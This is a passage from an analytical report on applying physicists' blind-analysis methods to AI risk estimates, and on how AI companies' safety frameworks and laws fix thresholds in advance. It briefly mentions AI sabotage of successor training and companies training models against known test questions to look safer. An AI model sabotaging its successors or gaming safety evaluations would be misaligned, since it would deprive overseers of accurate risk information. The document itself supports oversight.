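Registration stops a company from changing its plan after it has seen a test result. But the people who write the plan, and the experts who fill in its table, still know which answer the company wants. Particle physicists deal with this problem by hiding the answer. There appears to be no published case in which the people estimating AI risk did not know which system they were assessing, what the acceptance limit was or what their numbers added up to. The designs below, which apply the physicists' methods to AI, are untested.

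Assessors are not currently blinded. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report that named the model, Claude Opus 4.6, and argued for a conclusion about its risk. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so the assessors knew whose systems they were judging. There are also few risk scores to hide. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined 12 companies and found none that published probability or severity scores for its risk models.

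Researchers have measured some of the evidence for risk estimates blind, though. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a trial that gave novices virology-related laboratory tasks. An independent statistician randomly assigned who could use AI, and the staff who assessed the work never saw the assignments. Two couriers who took no part in the assessment collected the samples, which carried only codes, and the team mixed samples from both groups before testing them. After the trial but before unblinding, the team lowered the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure. This change would look suspicious if the team had known which group it helped.

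### Hiding the system, the limit and the purpose

A regulator or testing institute could remove the names of the system and its developer from the test results before outside experts see them. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems handle scientists' requests, did this for the three language models that judged the answers. It replaced folder names with codes, deleted the names of models and companies from the text, and withheld the cost per token because a price can identify the company.

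Experts on AI risk would have more clues to which system they were assessing. A record score on a hacking test points to one of a few companies, and news of a coming release narrows the list further. The experts also need some of the information that identifies the system, because they can't judge how many criminals will get access without knowing who the customers are and what safeguards apply. The company's own analysts would know which system it was anyway.

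Before blinding its experts, a regulator could test whether knowing a company's name affects their estimates. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven language models score answers that three of the seven wrote, with and without being told which model wrote each answer. The same comparison with human experts would show whether they find identical test results less alarming when told they come from a company they trust.

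The regulator could also keep the acceptance limit secret until the estimate is final, but companies reasonably expect to know the rules they have to meet. It could compromise by publishing the overall limit and hiding only the share that each scenario may use up. Past decisions would gradually reveal even that share. If an estimate of 8 passed and one of 12 failed, for example, the limit must lie somewhere between. Secrecy could also make tuning worse, because an analyst who would have stopped at 9.6 under a known limit of 10 would have a reason to keep lowering the estimate.

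Hiding the purpose of an estimate from the expert who makes it looks more promising, at least for the baseline. A higher baseline can raise or lower the added damage, depending on the formula, so an expert asked only how much ransomware cost small firms last year can't tell which way to skew the answer without seeing the formula. The panel's organisers would have to withhold the formula and word the questions carefully, because asking about "criminals with access to this AI" would reveal much about the purpose.

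Current practice is nearly the opposite of blinding. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives every expert the full risk model at the start and the combined results at the end. It also keeps the same experts throughout, because estimating one quantity helps them estimate the others. Many expert panels hide some information, usually who said what. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which studies language models as risk estimators, lists anonymous feedback among the core principles of the Delphi method, a long-established procedure in which experts revise their answers over several rounds. Anonymity may stop panellists from deferring to a famous colleague, but they can still know what answer the sponsor wants.

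### Hiding the combined result

KTeV's physicists saw their result only after a program had added a secret constant and perhaps reversed the sign. For a risk estimate, the disguise would work better on a logarithmic scale:

log10(shown) = s × log10(estimate) + C

The log10 of a number is the power of 10 that produces it, so log10 of 100 is 2. A custodian outside the company randomly picks C and s, which is either 1 or −1. Suppose that s is −1, C is 2.10 and the estimate is 20 expected deaths. The log10 of 20 is 1.30, and 2.10 − 1.30 = 0.80, so the screen shows 10 to the power of 0.80, or 6.3. The table applies this method to the analyst in the invented example, who lowered an estimate from 20 to below a limit of 10.

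| Revision | True estimate | Number on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 6.3 |
| Stricter definition of an attempt | 15 | 8.4 |
| Old cases excluded | 12 | 10.5 |
| Freak event excluded | 9.6 | 13.1 |

The analyst can see that excluding the freak event changes the result by a factor of 1.25, and can test the model's stability under other assumptions in the same way. The limit of 10 would be 12.6 on this scale, but the analyst doesn't know that and so can't tell that the last revision crossed it.

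Adding a constant to the estimate itself, as KTeV did, would fail here because the terms of a risk model multiply. An analyst who halved the number of attempts would know that the true estimate had also halved. If the number on the screen then fell by 10, the original estimate must have been 20. Working on the logarithmic scale avoids this, because halving the attempts halves or doubles the number on the screen whatever the estimate is.

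The disguise still has weak points. Fewer attempts can only lower the risk, so when the first revision raises the number on the screen, the analyst learns that s is −1. Entering 1 for all three terms makes the true estimate 1, and the screen then shows 126, so the analyst can work out C. The custodian's software would have to refuse such inputs and record every run. The most serious weakness is that the analyst could multiply 30 × 0.004 × 80 on a calculator. The custodian would therefore also have to withhold at least one term, such as the number of deaths per success, and even then an analyst with a rough idea of that term could roughly estimate the total.

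Physicists have worked out some of the details of blinding results with many parts. *Muon g-2* (2024) describes a calculation that combines data on many kinds of particle collision, each with its own hidden offset. Once every analysis is complete, the team removes the separate offsets but leaves a common one, so that it can compare the parts without knowing the total. Analysts could blind a risk model with nine scenarios in a similar way. They would finish each scenario separately, then see which ones mattered most, and learn the total only at the end. For the comparison, the custodian would multiply every scenario's estimate by the same hidden factor, which preserves their proportions.

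The range from which the custodian draws C also matters. If s were 1 and C could only lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the displayed number would never be more than about 26 per cent above the truth. *Precision measurements of muonium and muonic helium hyperfine structure at J-PARC* (2025) reports an offset drawn from a range much wider than the experiment's target precision. It also reports a rule that whoever writes the blinding program or holds the password cannot do the analysis. A company that made one of its own risk analysts the custodian would break that rule.

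None of this would stop a determined cheat. The muon team wanted to make accidental unblinding impossible, and MUSE's threat model also excludes the determined insider. The resources needed seem manageable, since *Data blinding for the nEDM experiment at PSI* (2019) says that blinding mainly took staff time to design, build and study the technique. A company would find it harder to meet the condition in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020), which counts an analysis as fully blind only if the team agrees beforehand to accept the unblinded result without changing any step.

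### The analyst knows which way is down

KTeV's random sign worked because nobody could tell which way a new cut would move the result. But a risk analyst who wants a low number knows, without seeing any result, that assuming fewer attacks will lower the estimate. The analyst in the invented example could have picked the lowest defensible option for each term with the result hidden and still arrived at 9.6.

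This is the main reason to expect less from blinding in risk assessment than in physics. Blinding can still keep analysts from stopping as soon as their estimate falls below the limit. If a spreadsheet error produced an estimate of 8, the analyst would see 15.7 on the screen. They would have no reason to prefer that number to any other, and so no special reason to leave it unchecked.

Blinding would also make deliberate tuning easier to spot. If the honest estimate is 12, an analyst who can see it needs only one favourable choice to pass, while a blind analyst who wants to be sure of passing has to make the favourable choice on every term. With ten terms and three equally defensible options for each, an analyst who ignored how the choices affected the result would pick the lowest option every time in only about one in 59,000 analyses, so a reviewer who found that pattern would have good reason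 to question it.

Blinding should work well for choices that don't obviously push the estimate up or down. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes a ransomware panel in which one expert gave the same figure for every task. A custodian could multiply each expert's answers by a different hidden factor before passing them to the analyst. That expert's answers would still all be the same, so the analyst could decide whether to exclude the expert without knowing whether this would raise or lower the total. But the hidden factors would also conceal another expert's mistake, a figure three times lower than the baseline, so somebody who took no part in the analysis would have to check for such errors.

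### Splitting the work, planting dummies and outside custody

One reply to the problem of known direction is to split the estimate among experts who never see one another's numbers. No expert could then calculate the overall estimate, because none would have all the terms, but each would still know which answer is welcome.

Splitting also has drawbacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* warns that experts who estimate narrow steps may each imagine a different attack, so the combined figure may not describe any possible attack. There may not be enough experts either. Dividing the ransomware panel's ten quantities among its nine members would leave roughly one expert for each, with nobody to correct a mistake. A separate panel of nine for every quantity would take 90 people, and the researchers had to approach 43 to find nine.

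A testing institute could also mix real test results with dummy ones. It could give the analysts five sets of results, only one of them from the new system, and ask for a risk estimate for each. *Methods for a blind analysis of isobar data* (2019) describes a similar method, in which the STAR collaboration mixed events from two kinds of nuclear collision so that analysts could not tell which was which. Specialists who needed the unmixed data to calibrate the detector had to stay out of the blind analysis. Likewise, the engineers who check that an AI test ran properly would have to stay out of the risk estimate.

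Analysts who don't know which results are real can't dismiss an inconvenient score as a fluke without doing the same for the dummy results. But they can still lower every estimate by assuming fewer attackers, because that assumption applies to all five sets. To catch this, the institute could include results from an older system whose risk others have already estimated. If the analysts' figure for that system were much lower, it would at least raise questions. The dummy results also have to look real, and actual test logs contain crashes and oddities that are hard to invent.

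Dummies can also expose honest mistakes. The nEDM physicists were looking for a slight separation of electric charge inside the neutron. Previous results had always been indistinguishable from zero, so an analysis that got the sign wrong would have looked fine. The blinding added an artificial signal, which made sign errors visible. A risk model has a similar weakness if every system so far has scored near zero on the most dangerous tasks, because nobody has seen whether the estimate would respond to a high score.

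The closest anyone has come to this in AI risk is the small test in which researchers planted three false probabilities and the reviewer objected to all of them. For one step of the attack, they had raised their own estimate from 50 to 85 per cent, and he suggested 60. The researchers had warned him that some values might be false, so he was probably more alert than usual. Planted values can therefore work as a check on reviewers, but a test without a warning would be fairer.

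All these designs need an outside custodian to hold the real results, the secret constant or the list of dummies. But most of the facts come from inside the company. *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that outsiders should produce only a fairly small part of the facts in a risk analysis, with the company reporting the rest. Staff who run the tests will know the scores before any custodian does. An outside custodian can therefore keep independent estimators blind, but not the company, which may still choose which facts to report. If the company also chooses and pays the custodian, it has the same influence over the custodian that the plants in Gujarat had over their auditors.

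### Removing names from what language models read

Language models are in some ways easier to blind than people, because a fresh session contains no memory of earlier ones. But a model has learned a lot about famous names in training. *Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) describes a way to measure how much this affects its answers. The analyst replaces names with codes such as "Gene_088", shuffles the rows, gives a language model the disguised data in one session and the original data in another, and compares the two answers.

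Cuccarese tried this on data about 100 candidate genes for each of four cancers, asking the model to rank the best 20 drug targets using only the data supplied. On average, about three of the 20 changed when the names were visible. The well-known cancer gene KRAS rose from fifth place to first, and the model's explanation mentioned existing drugs that were not in the data. In a similar test on large American companies, about seven of the 20 recommended shares changed. Some of these changes are due to chance, since language models' answers vary from run to run, and the cancer test used only one run per condition for each cancer. But the changes in the cancer rankings mostly favoured famous genes, which chance would not explain.

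Removing the names did not make the rankings more accurate, since the model found the same number of approved drug targets either way. Cuccarese claims only that the comparison shows the influence of names. Removing names also can't hide every clue. A mutation rate of 42 per cent in bowel cancer identifies KRAS about as surely as its name does, much as a record test score would identify an AI system.

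A company that used language models to estimate risk could run this comparison cheaply and publish both answers. The prompts for simulated expert panels in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* are already partly blind because they ask about a hypothetical system. Blinding is more relevant when a model reads a company's own safety report. Even with the names removed, the person who writes the prompt may still want a low number.

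### Checking that the blinding worked

A blinded estimate is more convincing if somebody checks the blinding. Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) did so in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, which tests whether guiding a generative model with experts' preferences improves its proposals for new crystals. A rater compared pairs of crystals, one from the guided model and one from the ordinary model, without knowing which was which. The team registered the evaluation beforehand and did not look at any results until all the votes were in.

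They also registered three audits. The rater's choices did not drift over time or favour one side of the screen, and the rater made the same choice every time a pair was secretly repeated (13 out of 13 in the main comparison). Excluding ties, the rater preferred the guided model's crystal in 65 per cent of pairs.

The rater was one of the authors, so the blinding mattered a great deal. The audits are good at catching carelessness, but they don't test whether the rater could recognise the guided model's work. Someone who knew what the guidance was meant to produce might have guessed which work was guided. An AI risk panel could use all three audits and then ask each expert to guess the system, the developer and the limit. If most of them guessed correctly, the blinding would have failed, however consistent their other answers were.

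### "Double-blind" evaluation has a different aim

Isaac, Messing and Lum (August 2026) announced what Google DeepMind called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary AI model. It kept secret the tester's questions, which a company might otherwise use in training, and the company's model weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Despite the name, it did not hide results from the people who judged them.

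Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *Double Blind Evals*. Both sides send their secrets to a secure enclave, a chip that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also issues a signed hash of the software it is running, which lets each side check what will happen to its data before sending it. In the pilot, the enclave ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on confidential questions about weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards. Staff at AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, then judged the answers, and they knew whose model had produced them.

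Keeping the questions secret prevents a company from training its model to refuse exactly those requests, which would make the model look safer than it is. It doesn't prevent an analyst from underestimating the risk by assuming too few attackers.

The same technology could help blind risk estimates, although nobody has proposed it for that. Trask and colleagues illustrate enclaves with two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. An enclave could combine several experts' numbers, compare the total with the limit and release nothing until all the experts had committed to their answers. That would reduce the need to trust a human custodian, but not the need to trust whoever runs the enclave. In the pilot, some of Google's code remained closed to inspection, and Google supplied the model, the cloud and the service that verified the software. A regulator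 would want someone else to supply at least the verification service.

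## What do AI companies and laws already fix in advance, and has it held?

AI companies settle some questions before they test a new system, but far fewer than a full registration would require. Their safety frameworks list the dangers but mostly don't specify how the company will decide whether a particular system is dangerous.

### Thresholds without tests

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 has four thresholds. A system reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and the second if it can do the work of the few specialists able to develop new ones. The third applies to systems that could plausibly sabotage something important, such as the training of their successors. The fourth applies when AI automates research or dramatically speeds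 it up.

The fourth is the most precise. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also counts it as met if AI improves, or Anthropic expects it to improve, at twice the earlier rate, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Twice the rate means two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, so a year at twice the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

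None of the four states a level of estimated risk, and Anthropic doesn't fix the tests either, writing that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a system has passed a threshold. Instead it wants developers to make a strong argument that their systems are safe, and concedes that developers may disagree widely about what a good risk assessment is.

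OpenAI's main framework dates from April 2025, and the company confirmed in May 2026 that it remains the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares it with the frameworks that Google DeepMind, xAI and others had published by December 2025. The table gives one threshold from each of four companies.

| Company | What the company fixed | What it still has to judge |
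|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help towards known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic training | Which tests to use, and how strong the argument for safety must be |
| OpenAI | "Meaningful" help for novices making known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | What is meaningful, and when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Google DeepMind | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | How to estimate the added harm |
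| xAI | A dishonesty rate below one half on MASK, a public benchmark (2025 version) | How a dishonesty rate relates to harm |

xAI's limit is the easiest for an outsider to check, since it names both a test and a number. But it applies to a dishonesty rate, not a probability of harm. xAI also described its thresholds as ones it "may utilize", which is hardly a promise.

OpenAI's baseline year is probably the most useful entry for preventing tuning, because it stops the company from using a rival's latest model as the baseline. Anthropic does something similar for new kinds of weapons, giving the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. The company can still argue that other companies' systems make its own contribution to the risk less important. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the risk report needs approval from both Anthropic's board and the Long-Term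 Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors.

### The tests Anthropic used to specify

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was more specific. It named placeholder tasks for measuring how well a model could act on its own, set aside 1 per cent of computing power for capability elicitation, and required tests every three months. It also required a sixfold safety buffer, so that the tests would give a warning while a model was still well short of a dangerous level.

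In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits four shortfalls from the first year. One round of tests was three days late. Staff replaced the placeholder tasks with others they thought better. Some tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and counting the best one. In one domain, the tests weren't designed to establish the buffer. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval to six months, stopped specifying tests in advance and dropped the fixed buffer.

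Anthropic's reasons were sensible, since fixed tests can miss new dangers and its best tests were changing too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also disclosed the shortfalls itself, whereas none of the Danish researchers who changed their primary outcomes had admitted it in their papers. But it dealt with three of the four shortfalls by relaxing the rule, and after that outsiders had no list of planned tests to compare with the results.

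### Two revisions before Claude Opus 4

Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025, was the first model to which Anthropic applied ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards that includes a security standard against model theft. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed that standard so that it no longer covered theft by any sophisticated insider, where previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The company therefore no longer had to protect the model against, for example, a skilled employee acting alone.

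Anthropic called the revision minor and gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. It was concerned about large numbers of people getting access to a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets around a model's refusals on almost any subject, than through theft, which it said few employees could carry out. For its threshold on AI research, it thought the main danger was sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't require theft.

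This is a reasonable argument, and the old standard may well have been stricter than the danger justified. But the argument doesn't rest on any new discovery, and Anthropic could have made it on 31 March, when it last revised the policy and left the standard as it was. The company may have thought harder about the wording as the deadline approached, or it may have realised that it couldn't meet the old standard in time. The changelog entry would have been the same either way, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

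The March revision removed a commitment that matters more for risk estimates: Anthropic's promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Anthropic dropped it because capabilities don't come in neat levels and the rule would have added needless complexity. Less than two months later, it released its first model at the new level. The old promise would have made Anthropic describe the next set of tests before it had a model likely to fail them, when a company has the least reason to make them easy.

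### The 2026 rewrite

Under its first policy, Anthropic had to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the strict requirements are now in the second group, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

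Anthropic explains this as a collective action problem. If one careful company stops and the others carry on, the least careful ones determine the pace of development, and the world may be less safe. Anthropic promises to delay development either when it is clearly ahead in building a highly capable model or when all competitors with such models can show they have contained the risk.

Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. In principle that is the right time to change a rule, since nobody can accuse the company of escaping a pause that was already due. But on 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had written that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for AI research, so it had some idea that the old rules might soon become burdensome. The argument about rivals may still have been the real reason,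 and nothing published settles the question.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) only promised to investigate cyber capabilities and set no threshold that would trigger safeguards, though METR listed cyber operations among the subjects it covered. The current policy has no cyber threshold either, so some accounts of the rewrite overstate the loss of a cyber category. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify, but thinks that in practice the company needs to deal with them.

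The rewrite also introduced public goals, which Anthropic doesn't treat as hard commitments. One of them looks much like a registered plan, because it stated a deadline and a comparison in advance. In February 2026, the company aimed to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or beat everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing the method with bounties that ran from April to September. The weakness is that Anthropic itself judges whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate".

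A company can also break a commitment without noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026 and downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February. It didn't know about the gap when it wrote the earlier verdict, so there is no need to suspect a motive. But an outsider who compared February's report with the policy could not have found the mistake.

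Anthropic dropped the duty to pause but clarified in April that it remained free to do so in any circumstances. On 30 November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. A company can thus become more cautious while its written commitments get weaker. But an optional pause doesn't bind the company when it would rather go ahead, which is when a pre-specified method is meant to apply.

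### When the tests ran out

A company can keep a threshold but run out of good tests for it. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that reaching that conclusion confidently required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The evidence included a survey of staff about how they used the model.

METR reviewed this evidence and thought the survey showed little about the risk. The survey covered few people, offered coarse answers and framed its questions poorly, and earlier METR research had found that people are bad at judging such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Later evidence, including METR's own tests, led it to agree that the risk was very low.

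According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had saturated by August, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum to be told apart. The company still rated the risk "low", but with less confidence.

Anthropic was revising the definition of the threshold at the same time. The February policy spoke of AI compressing two years of progress into one, which readers could take to mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In April the company clarified that it meant the first. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a rough calculation that shows how much this matters. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as on better algorithms, so algorithms alone would have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall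 progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure:

required speed-up of researchers = 2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times

The reading Anthropic chose is therefore much harder to meet than the one it ruled out. Cotra thinks the speed-up needed by now is closer to tenfold, because AI has already helped find the easier improvements.

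On 8 July, Anthropic revised the definition again. Constant or slowing overall progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company reasoned that AI might then only be making up for a slowdown from other causes, whereas the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement. It added that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". The cut-off date for the models in its August risk report was a week later.

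METR examined that report with access to a private version and a lot of unpublished data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concluded that Anthropic had crossed it. Capabilities had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before.

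Readers can't easily check who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the reasons for thinking that AI had caused the acceleration. Anthropic said it wanted to keep the information from helping other developers. That reason is believable, and METR could at least report that the redactions existed. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

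Anthropic then declared that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the announcement from a prospectus Anthropic amended on 10 November. The company based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had published a system card (a document describing a model and its tests) that placed its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below the threshold, though with some uncertainty.

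Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses this threshold. On a literal reading, the company could say that it has met the threshold but none of its models has, so this requirement would not apply.

The April and July revisions both made the threshold harder to meet, as one would expect from motivated estimation. But Anthropic explained both, and the July revision addresses a real ambiguity. Anthropic also declared the threshold met four months after the July revision, so it did not use the revisions to deny the result for long. It may have helped that the declaration appeared in a prospectus, since companies can be sued for misleading investors in one.

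### If a rival goes first

OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

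Fortune (2025) reported that this could even lead OpenAI to release a model posing a "critical risk", though it had promised not to release anything above "medium risk". The contrast is a little misleading, because the old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, while the new categories describe what a system can do before safeguards are applied. OpenAI can release a highly capable system under either version if it judges the safeguards good enough.

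A clause like this is better than an improvised exception, since everyone knows the conditions beforehand and OpenAI has promised to declare any departure. But it reintroduces a rival's system as a baseline, and OpenAI itself decides whether the added risk is meaningful.

The framework has since produced an unwelcome result for the company. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out that Astra, a then-unreleased model, had reached the framework's highest threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI had concluded this only the night before, from tests run over the previous few days and from expert assessments. At that threshold, it requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

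So OpenAI kept its commitment on the threshold quickly and publicly, but it is harder to tell whether it kept its commitment on safeguards. The model GPT-6.2 Astra is now publicly available, which the framework allows if OpenAI considers the risk sufficiently minimised. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, says the company never specified how confident it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

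### What the laws require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. It is the most demanding of the current rules on risk estimation. According to METR's comparison, companies that sign must define measurable, capability-based risk tiers for each serious risk, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They may add risk estimates to the definitions but don't have to.

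Signatories must also describe how they will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must build risk models and use state-of-the-art methods to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may express the result in numbers or words. They choose the scenarios, formulas and sources themselves. The Code thus requires an estimate and an acceptance rule but, unlike the Dutch manual for chemical sites, doesn't fix the method for either. If a company changes its framework, it must explain the change and give the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days.

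The Code does fix a list of risks that signatories must assess, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. In 2025, OpenAI moved manipulation out of its main framework and said it would handle the subject through its terms of service. Manipulation reappears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet the EU and Californian rules. A fixed list offers modest protection against a company leaving out an awkward category.

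California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer defines its thresholds and assesses whether a model has reached them, but the developer chooses both the thresholds and the method of assessment. It can also change a threshold first and explain afterwards, because it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. A justification like the one Anthropic gave for narrowing its security standard would presumably be enough.

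It is also unclear which document the law binds. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary and says it covers legal requirements that differ from the policy in separate documents. OpenAI likewise has one framework for the law and another for internal practices that go further. A company may therefore be able to weaken the better-known document without having to explain the change to the state, though both companies have so far published their reasons.

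New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million. Like SB 53, the Act requires a company to describe a method but doesn't prescribe one. The register New York has opened under the Act lists companies, not plans for individual risk assessments.

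Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require a yearly independent audit of each large developer, which the other laws do not. An auditor still needs a standard to check the company's conduct against. The auditor can check the dates of risk reports if the framework requires one every six months. But if the framework requires only a "strong argument" that a system is safe, the auditor has to judge the argument, and two competent auditors could disagree.

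### How this compares with registering a trial

The closest medical equivalent of a safety framework is a hospital's general policy on running trials, which may be good but doesn't specify the next trial's primary outcome. The table compares the US duty to register trials with the two AI regimes already in operation.

| | US clinical trial | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
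| Detail | The outcome, treatment and number of patients for one trial | Risk tiers and an acceptance rule for all the company's covered models | The company's approach to thresholds and safeguards |
| Timing | No later than 21 days after the first patient enrols | A framework that the company can revise between models | A framework that the company can revise, with reasons due within 30 days |
| Outside custody | A public registry that keeps every version | The AI Office receives each version | None before publication; the company posts the framework on its own website |
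| Checking | Drug regulators, journals and anyone who reads the registry | The AI Office, plus outside evaluators for many models | The state can seek penalties if a company breaks its own framework |

The AI rules are stronger than trial registration in one respect. A company that ignores the framework it published under SB 53 breaks the law, while a researcher who registers a trial and then reports a different outcome usually does not. But a company can hardly break a rule that specifies so little about how to estimate risk. It could run several versions of a test, choose the most favourable and stay within its framework, unless it had promised to use a particular version.

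The other large gap is that neither the EU Code nor SB 53 requires a dated plan before the first test that counts toward the assessment. Both have companies report on their assessments around the time they release a model, when they already know the results. The AI Office could compare a company's old and new frameworks and see that a threshold had changed, but it couldn't see which test results the company had seen when it decided to change it.

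In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposes legislation that could narrow this gap (Amodei, 2026). He wants laws on risk assessment and auditing, and evaluators who work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. They could see which tests staff ran and dropped before the final report, which an annual auditor would have to reconstruct. Anthropic says it has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

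The usefulness of outside reviews will depend on their terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it but did neither, and METR expected later work to have different terms. Anthropic's current policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company, requires the Trust to approve each reviewer and discourages the use of reviewers who depend entirely on such work. These rules would exclude the worst arrangements in Gujarat, where auditors depended for their income on fees from the plants they inspected, but Anthropic still selects the reviewer. The policy also provides for a roughly annual outside check of whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but this check explicitly does not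 cover whether the company's conclusions about risk were right.

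## What if the method fixed in advance turns out to be wrong?

When Anthropic revised its policy, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was tuning its rules or fixing bad ones. Physicists left a clearer record when one of their plans failed. They followed the plan, found a mistake in it, and reported both the planned result and the corrected results.

### A blind test with the wrong baseline

In 2018 the STAR collaboration at Brookhaven National Laboratory collected data to look for the chiral magnetic effect, a predicted process in which the magnetic field of an off-centre collision between two nuclei can push positive and negative particles apart. Earlier experiments had seen charges separate, but ordinary processes cause that too. STAR therefore compared collisions of ruthenium nuclei with collisions of zirconium nuclei. Both nuclei contain 96 protons and neutrons in total, but ruthenium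 has 44 protons and zirconium has 40. The physicists expected any chiral magnetic effect to be about 15 per cent stronger in ruthenium, and the separation from ordinary processes to be nearly equal in both.

*Methods for a blind analysis of isobar data* describes three steps of blinding. Analysts first tuned their code on files that mixed the two kinds of collision, and then froze it. Next they received unlabelled files, each with only one kind of collision and too few events to reveal which, and could correct only for changes in the detector between half-hour runs. Finally, the collaboration revealed the labels, and someone from outside each group ran that group's frozen code on all the data.

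The criteria for success were also fixed in advance, and *Status of CME Search Before Isobar Collisions and Methods of Blind Analysis* (Tribedy, 2020) lists them. The main one was that charge separation, adjusted for how unevenly the particles fly out, should be larger in ruthenium than in zirconium. The ratio of ruthenium to zirconium should also be higher for this measure than for a comparison measure that the magnetic field can't affect.

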